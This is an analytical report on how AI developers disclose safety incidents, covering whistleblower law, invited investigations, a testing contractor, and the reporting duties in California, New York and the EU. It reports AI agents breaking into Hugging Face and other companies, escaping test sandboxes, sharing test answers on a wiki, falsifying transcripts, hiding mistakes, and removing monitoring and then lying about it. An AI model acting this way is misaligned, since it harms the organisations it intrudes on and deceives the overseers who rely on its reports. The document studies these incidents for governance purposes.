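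A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. US law already requires online services to report child abuse material that they know about, without making them search for it. Lawmakers could likewise require a cloud provider to preserve its records and notify an authority when it receives credible evidence that a customer's agent has entered someone else's system. In the German wiki case, the edits could then have been traced from an Azure address to OpenAI without anyone reading the agents' instructions. But the moderator would first have had to realise that the edits were more than spam and complain to Microsoft.

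*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes several roles for compute providers, including keeping records and checking what customers tell regulators. A customer could evade some of these checks by dividing its work among several providers or moving it to a country that doesn't require them. The checks are also worth much less when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google, Meta and xAI, which their founders control, all run large data centres of their own, so for much of their work they would be reporting on themselves. A duty on compute providers would therefore give outsiders less independent evidence about these companies than about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power and already account for most of the dated incidents of 2026.

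## Employees and outside investigators as independent sources

A company has less control over disclosure when someone else has the evidence and is free to publish it. Employees can often read logs that outsiders cannot. A developer may also give outside investigators access to those logs, and other researchers can study its models' public behavior without permission.

Employees are the best source on whether a company missed an incident or withheld it, because that depends on what its staff knew and when. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway. Reuters relied on people familiar with the matter for its claim that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks.

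### What OpenAI's departing staff signed

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

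Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported on company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made a matching promise to them.

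The threat could work even if OpenAI never acted on it. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had promised not to voice them. In Dye's model of disclosure, silent companies benefit from the same uncertainty.

A former employee can now say that OpenAI takes too many risks, but may still break a contract by describing a particular unpublished incident, because OpenAI did not withdraw its confidentiality agreements. These agreements matter more for the disclosure of incidents than restrictions on criticism do.

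A private company can also put pressure on former staff by deciding who may sell shares, and the documents Vox reported on gave OpenAI that power. A stock-market listing weakens this power, because shareholders can sell to anyone once any initial ban on sales expires.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them.

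### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and all four who still did signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
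- let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who has seen only part of an investigation could wrongly conclude that managers were ignoring a danger and publish private data or details of an unrepaired flaw. The signatories answered that staff should first use the company's anonymous process if it has an adequate one. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who expose illegal acts, do little for AI staff because many of the risks that worry them involve no illegal act.

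Later in 2024, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, which forbids retaliation and describes an anonymous hotline. That October, Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Publishing a policy lets outsiders check who hears complaints and whether contractors can make them. To judge whether the policy works, they would also need to know how many complaints staff made and what happened next.

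Internal complaints may be decided by people the controller chose. If an engineer at Meta objected to Zuckerberg's own decision, the directors who heard the complaint would owe him their seats. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust could in principle hear such a complaint more independently, although many of the foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board.

### Which employees the law protects

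California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from using contracts or threats to stop covered employees from raising certain dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the employee who complained, and share complaints with officers and directors every quarter. If a complaint accuses an officer or director, the company must not share it with that person.

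These protections have three main limits:

- **Who:** A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer who finds an incident while repairing a server may not either.
- **What:** The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
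- **To whom:** The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The Act does not protect an employee who tells a journalist or the victim.

The German wiki incident was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who wanted to expose it would have needed reason to believe that the company had broken SB 53 itself, for example by failing to report an incident that the Act covers. Even then, the employee could safely have told the attorney general but not Reuters. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. It gives the engineer at the server some protection, but only if the conduct seems illegal.

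Federal securities law protects people who report possible violations to the SEC, whether the company is private or listed. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about a similar waiver and a requirement to get the company's consent before contacting federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

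A bipartisan federal bill would cover more of the risks that don't involve breaking a law. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage current and former staff from going to the federal government. The bill would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Unlike SB 53, it does not require that 50 people be at risk.

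Senator Grassley, who chairs a different committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions the same day. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support to the chairman of the committee handling the bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no action since the referral and only one cosponsor among that committee's 23 members.

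Even if Congress passed the bill, it would mainly protect people who went to the government or complained internally. The EU's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, goes further. It protects contractors and former workers, and it also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

### Six days at OpenAI

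Investigators who enter with a company's permission can see far more than a journalist can, but the company helps set the terms. The best-documented example is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI requested (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' terms of access in unusual detail.

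The three researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began their first visit that evening. It ended on 31 July, and they returned on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for six days in all. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

On their first visit, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board never joined the attack, and this search was likely to miss them. After the researchers objected that the records were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board. Allowing for overlap, the two sets totalled about 1,300 transcripts, so the first contained only 22% of what the researchers eventually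 reviewed.

To test whether the new set was complete, the researchers then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the separate copy of the board's messages, they would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them how much was missing.

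Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but had to request data rather than search the company's systems themselves. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of large-scale tampering but could not rule it out.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The researchers checked its work where they could, found errors, and expected they had missed others.

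OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

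The scope of the inquiry limited it more than the redactions did. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs its staff had noticed in late May. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had proposed about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or whether similar incidents had happened before. The study is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did in July, but it cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI withheld what they knew in May.

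OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the earlier events. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate the report's key findings. METR and Redwood neither saw the report before publication nor checked it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants broader access in future, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data, and wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation.

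### One contractor and four developers

Some outsiders have evidence because a developer pays them to test its models. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 45 employees, runs pre-release cybersecurity exercises for several frontier developers. It supplied the exercises in which a fault gave Anthropic's models internet access and they entered outside systems. The same fault gave internet access to models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, which also broke into the systems of real organisations.

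Neither Irregular nor its four customers noticed the incidents until July, although some dated from the spring. Irregular said they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The first two victim organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic found the problem when it reviewed old test runs and alerted Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the affected developers in late July.

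Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google published nothing about this until 18 September, when it confirmed a story in *The Wall Street Journal*. Google had known since the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

| Developer | Who controls it | When it learned | When the public learned | Who published first |
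|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Foundation | Late July | Early August | OpenAI |
| Meta | Founder | Late July | By 7 August | Meta |
| Google | Parent company's founders | End of July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |

This is the fairest available comparison of how developers with different owners handle disclosure, because all four learned of the same fault at about the same time. Founder control does not explain the results, since founders control both Meta, which took about two weeks, and Google, which took seven. With only one incident or group of incidents per company, the difference could also reflect how each company judged the severity.

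Google told the companies involved but not the public. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google gave two reasons for this. The intrusions had caused no harm, and Google did not regard them as misalignment because the model had stopped when it identified the systems as real. Google therefore knew of the incidents but withheld them because it believed it had no duty to disclose them. Fear of being the first to admit a problem cannot explain its silence after early August, because three competitors had already published by then.

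Irregular knew throughout those seven weeks that Google was affected. In early August, a reporter asked whether the fault had affected any customers besides the three already named, and Irregular refused to go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted at the time, so outsiders could guess that Google was affected but couldn't confirm it.

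Later that month Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a blog post that it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented. Irregular did not mention Google or say how many incidents there had been, and it argued that the disclosures all concerned one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several intrusions a single incident.

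Irregular's contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they required this silence. Irregular may have chosen to let its customers speak first, and it had its own reason to say little, since the fault was in its test environment. Because the market is concentrated, this small tester's customers include most of the frontier developers. That gave Irregular a view across four companies that no regulator had, but it also meant Irregular had a lot to lose by embarrassing one of them.

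SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that customers should be able to find out whether a fault discovered later affected their own tests. That would help the developers, but to inform the public, the tester would also need a right to publish. Google's own security team, Project Zero, offers a model. When it finds a flaw in another company's software, it normally gives the company 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began announcing which product had a flaw within a week of notifying the company. With a contractual right to do the same, Irregular could have told the public in early August that Gemini was involved. Under the 90-day rule alone, it would have had to wait until late October, more than a month after the press had the story.

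### Testing without permission

Researchers who work without a company's permission do not have to agree with it on the scope of an inquiry or submit a draft to it. The researchers who found the German wiki and those at Transluce worked largely from public records, and OpenAI could not edit their findings. But the researchers could only infer who ran the agents and what the agents were trying to do.

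Researchers who test a company's product directly have less freedom, because they must accept its terms of service to open an account. Developers commonly forbid users to get around safety filters or reverse-engineer a model, and a test for dangerous behaviour may require either. The company can also close a researcher's account without suing. Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films, as he and Gary Marcus described in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2024.

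A company can also use its terms of use against critics in court. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and produced examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles, OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with prompts that broke those terms. The newspaper had a commercial interest in the result, but OpenAI's reply might also deter an academic with no legal department from running a similar test.

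*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for researchers who test models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow set rules, such as protecting users' privacy and telling the company about a flaw before publishing it. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

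The main objection is that someone who wants to misuse a model can claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or giving researchers a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting would help the company tell researchers from attackers, but if the company chose whom to approve, it could exclude its critics.

US law only partly protects outside researchers who test AI systems. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. That policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and its definition of security research may not cover a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI bias and similar problems from a law against breaking digital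 locks, partly because it found that the real obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove.

A safe harbour would make it easier to test models that the public can use. But it would have revealed little about the main incidents of 2026, because the researchers who investigated the wiki did not need an OpenAI account, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was available only inside the company.

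### Access and freedom to publish

The people with the most access to evidence generally have the least freedom to publish it.

| Source | Access to evidence | Independence from the developer | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Internal logs, messages and decisions, depending on the job | Low: the developer pays them, and they may own its shares | Low: confidentiality agreements, with legal protection mainly for reports to authorities |
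| Invited investigators, such as METR and Redwood | Records the developer agrees to provide | Moderate: unpaid in this case, but they depend on future invitations | Moderate: the developer sets the scope and can redact |
| Contractors, such as Irregular | Records of their own tests, sometimes for several developers | Low: developers are their customers | Unclear: the contracts are private |
| Researchers without permission | Public traces and publicly available models | High | High, but with a risk of lawsuits or account bans |

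Employees and outside investigators are more useful together as sources. The wiki researchers could show what the agents had posted but not what OpenAI's managers knew. Reuters' sources could describe what the managers knew, but without the posts, OpenAI could have dismissed an anonymous claim about an unnamed website far more easily. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day after Reuters published both the researchers' findings and its sources' account.

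### What companies have reason to keep secret

Companies have good reasons for some confidentiality. An account of a break-in can help other attackers if the victim has not fixed the flaw. Transcripts may contain customers' conversations or a victim's data. An agent's written reasoning can help competitors copy a model, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the quotations in METR's study.

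Narrower limits would address much of this concern. A deadline such as Project Zero's gives a victim time to fix the problem, and investigators can remove names or paraphrase reasoning, as Wijk and colleagues did. Readers can at least learn from their statement about the redactions whether the missing material matters. But readers still have to trust investigators who may hope to be invited back, so it would help to have a second reviewer with no such interest check the redactions.

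None of these limits would satisfy a company that wants to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, because admitting the incident at all exposes it to both. But a developer can usually say when an incident happened, when it found out, what kind of organisation was affected and whether it has told the victim, all without exposing a security flaw or a trade secret. Google confirmed most of these facts in September without naming the companies that Gemini had entered. Neither of its reported reasons for staying silent until then concerned security, privacy or trade secrets.

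## Reporting duties in force and what they miss

Google did not disclose Gemini's three intrusions for seven weeks, apparently because it believed it had no duty to do so. It may well have been right under the reporting laws now in force. The effectiveness of such a law depends on who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what a company risks by not reporting.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
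|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | The governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | The European Commission's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" | The same definition as California's |
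| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| What becomes public | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Nothing automatically | An anonymised annual summary, from 2028 |

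All three laws require a report to an authority, and none requires the company to tell the public or the victim.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

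- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

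Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model acting in particular ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

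Only the last kind of incident can occur without hurting anyone. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. If an engineer notices strange behaviour in May and managers understand it in July, the company can argue that it discovered the incident in July. The law also does not require anyone to search old logs. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be penalised for failing to do so, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

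A report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the researchers who found the German wiki could have reported it to the state themselves. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

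All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, Cal OES may have to leave out much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company had which incident.

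SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. They can be fined for failing to follow the framework, or for making materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. A company that ignored a warning after promising a better response in its framework could therefore break the law even if it had no incident to report.

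Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential as well. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish information about these assessments.

### New York's deadline and its register of owners

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of an incident but sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision, though the law does not specify whose knowledge inside the company counts.

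Reports will be exempt from New York's public records law. But the new office can make rules, and the Act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could require developers to publish more about incidents without new legislation. The governor has signed this final version (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties ten times as high.

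The Act also requires large developers to register and name some of their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed, it has to name only those with an interest of 50% or more in the developer.

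The section does not define "interest", which could mean a share of equity or a share of votes, and the register might show who controls a listed company under only one of these readings. The table applies both to the shareholdings described earlier.

| Developer | Owners named if "interest" means equity | Owners named if it means votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nobody, since Zuckerberg has about 13% | Zuckerberg, with about 61% |
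| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | SpaceX, and probably Musk, who controls SpaceX's votes |
| Google | Alphabet, its parent | Alphabet; Page and Brin pass 50% only if the office counts them together |
| Anthropic | Nobody | The founders' company, with 50.1% of the general vote |
| OpenAI (private) | The foundation, Microsoft and anyone else with 5% | The same if they hold 5% of the votes |

If ownership is read as equity, New York would learn the most about OpenAI's owners and might learn nothing about who controls Meta or Anthropic. Securities filings already show who controls the listed companies, so the register would add little about them. Its main use may be to identify the owners of private developers.

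It is also unclear whether the public will see the owners' names. The office must publish a list of registered developers without their contact details. Because the Act excludes only those details, the office might be free to publish owners' names, but the Act does not clearly require it to. A developer that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

### The EU's wider definition

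In the EU, the duty falls on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
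- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to trigger a report in Europe, so a chatbot's contribution to a single suicide could qualify. In California, the developer would have to report the death only if it resulted from a loss of control or one of the other listed events.

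The Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods that start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category is especially relevant to AI agents because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity.

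OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. It must still comply with the Act, but it has not accepted the Code's deadlines.

Fines under the EU AI Act can be much larger than in the United States. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, while a first failure to report in New York would cost it at most $1 million. But the Act protects companies' trade secrets and does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

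### Illinois and outside auditors

In 2026 Illinois passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact to protect the public* (2026). The reporting laws do not address incidents that a company misses, but an auditor might find them. Anthropic did not notice its visa forms for as long as 13 months, and no reporting deadline could have started during that time. Whether audits close this gap depends on how much of the logs auditors can read and whom they must tell about their findings.

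### The Hugging Face breach

Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. That rules out the first three kinds of incident in SB 53. Whether it was the fourth kind is arguable and depends on each part of the definition's wording.

The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The best evidence of deception is that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied. The quoted phrase applies if they did so to mislead OpenAI. But if they were only trying to reach the internet and improve their test scores, OpenAI could say that they had defeated its controls without deceiving it.

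OpenAI could also invoke the exception for evaluations, but it probably does not apply. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. In a July statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the company said that the models were being "internally tested on a benchmark of cyber capabilities". A test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception.

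The last requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk. In favor of finding one, the agents carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed, which is conduct the definition lists, and OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented". Against it, the agents were seeking information about a test, which falls far short of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the break-in, 15 days from 20 July, when it traced the break-in to its own agents. It told the public on 21 July, but a public statement does not replace a report to Cal OES. If the behaviour that staff noticed in late May was already a critical safety incident, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the break-in.

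In the EU, the argument for a duty to report is somewhat stronger. A break-in to a company's servers could count as serious harm to property, though it fits better under the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before their release, and the main model in the attack was one that OpenAI used only internally. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The Act may therefore have covered only some of the agents, and OpenAI would have had to work out what each model did before it knew whether it had to report the attack.

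### The visa forms

SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the 20 visa applications. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model had been told to fill in a practice form and moved to the real one when the practice form failed to load. If the model deceived anyone, it was the State Department, and SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. The department said its systems were never compromised.

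The event does not meet the EU definition either, because nobody suffered serious harm and the event had no evident connection with EU rights. Nineteen of the forms also predate SB 53, but the same event would fall outside the law today.

### The German wiki

The wiki is a closer case than the visa forms, but probably still falls outside SB 53. Agents used it to share answers to a timed research test, which could have misled OpenAI about each agent's performance. Some also discussed ways to escape their sandbox, but discussing an escape differs from using deception to carry one out. It would also be hard to show that sharing test answers on a dormant website materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

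The wiki was in Germany, so the EU was the more natural place to report the incident. The damage was mostly unwanted edits that a moderator had to delete, which hardly counts as serious harm to property.

| Case | California | EU | New York, had its law been in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case under the Code | Arguable |
| Visa forms | No duty | No duty | No duty |
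| German wiki | Probably no duty | Doubtful, but OpenAI filed a report | Probably no duty |

In California, the third explanation of silence applies to the visa forms and probably to the wiki, because no state rule required a report. The other explanations still apply, since Anthropic failed to detect the visa forms for months, and OpenAI knew of the wiki and kept it from the public.

### Do nearly all the incidents fall outside California's law?

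Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents and write that "nearly every incident here appears to fall outside" SB 53. They add that each incident would need a separate legal analysis, which they do not attempt.

They are right about the first three kinds of incident, since none of their cases involved a documented death or injury. They are also right about several cases under the fourth kind, because some took place in simulations built to provoke bad behaviour, which the law excludes, and in others the agents misled an outsider rather than their developer.

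At least three of their cases are arguable, however. One is the Hugging Face breach. Another is the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, when copies of the model left themselves instructions to hide mistakes and often followed them. This deception occurred in ordinary training and could mislead OpenAI's graders, among others. The third is the model that directed itself to ignore the developer's messages. In each case, lawyers would have to argue whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase no court has interpreted.

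An incident too recent for the study fits the wording better than any of these. On 6 October, an OpenAI agent removed monitoring from a program and then told the user that it had not. The agent was doing internal coding work, so the exception for evaluations would not apply, and it misled someone working for its developer about the developer's own monitoring. The only open question is whether the incident meets the wording on catastrophic risk.

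Lemieux and Abouzeid's claim therefore holds if developers read that last requirement strictly, and they have good reason to. A developer decides first whether its own incident qualifies, and if it decides not to report, the state may never be able to review that decision.

SB 53 has other gaps that a different reading would not fix. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to qualify. If agents probed 50 websites and did minor damage to each, the developer would assess each incident separately.

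The California Department of Technology reviews parts of SB 53 every year, but it has no instruction to reconsider what counts as an incident. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers.

### The report OpenAI may not have owed

OpenAI nevertheless sent the European Commission a serious-incident report about the German wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this on 7 September, three days after Reuters published the story (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The Commission said it was examining the report and remained in contact with the company, but announced no enforcement action.

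Hennis, who sells training in AI compliance, doubts that the law required the report, largely for the reasons given above. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, that would be a further reason for doubt.

Filing was still a sensible precaution. Signatories to the Code agree that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so OpenAI conceded little by filing. Relying on a narrow reading of the law would also have looked bad just after the company had acknowledged not disclosing the incident. And with fines of up to 3% of turnover, even a small risk of misreading the law could outweigh the effort of writing a report. Large penalties can therefore lead companies to report incidents near the threshold, which a $1 million maximum is less likely to do.

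The Commission did not reveal when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the EU's reporting duty made the company act any sooner. If OpenAI filed the report in August, a regulator knew about the wiki while the public did not. If OpenAI filed it after Reuters published, the press prompted the report.

The Code also calls for companies to track more than they must report. Hennis points out that near misses, which the AI Act never mentions, appear in three of the Code's measures, including the one on when a company should reassess its safety framework. Another measure suggests monitoring public forums for signs of how people use a model. A company that searched forums for traces of its own agents might have found the wiki, but the Code lists forum monitoring only as one possible method.

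### What Washington has asked for

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. After Anthropic disclosed the visa forms in October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer mentions no statute behind this demand and no penalty for ignoring it.

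A White House statement does not by itself create a legal duty for private companies. To fine a company for not disclosing an incident, the government would normally need authority from Congress or a term in a contract. The demand can still have an effect because the government buys AI systems and can put pressure on developers in other ways. "Immediately" has no fixed meaning here, and it is unclear whether "disclose" means telling the public or only the government.

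A few days later, the Force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. When Hoefer wrote in November, the process still had no published trigger, deadline or confidentiality rule. The Force has also set a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors. As in Illinois, how useful the auditors are for finding incidents will depend on their access to the logs.

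The guidance that NIST, CISA and the NSA published on 16 October is more specific but voluntary. It gives developers a channel for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the AI agents did and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

The guidance's definition of a control incident covers far more than SB 53 does, since it requires neither injury nor deception. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like a control incident, and the wiki would probably qualify if the agents' use of it was "significant". The guidance covers only training and evaluation, so a similar failure in a product that customers use would have to be reported through another channel. A developer that reports none of these cases faces no penalty under the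 guidance.

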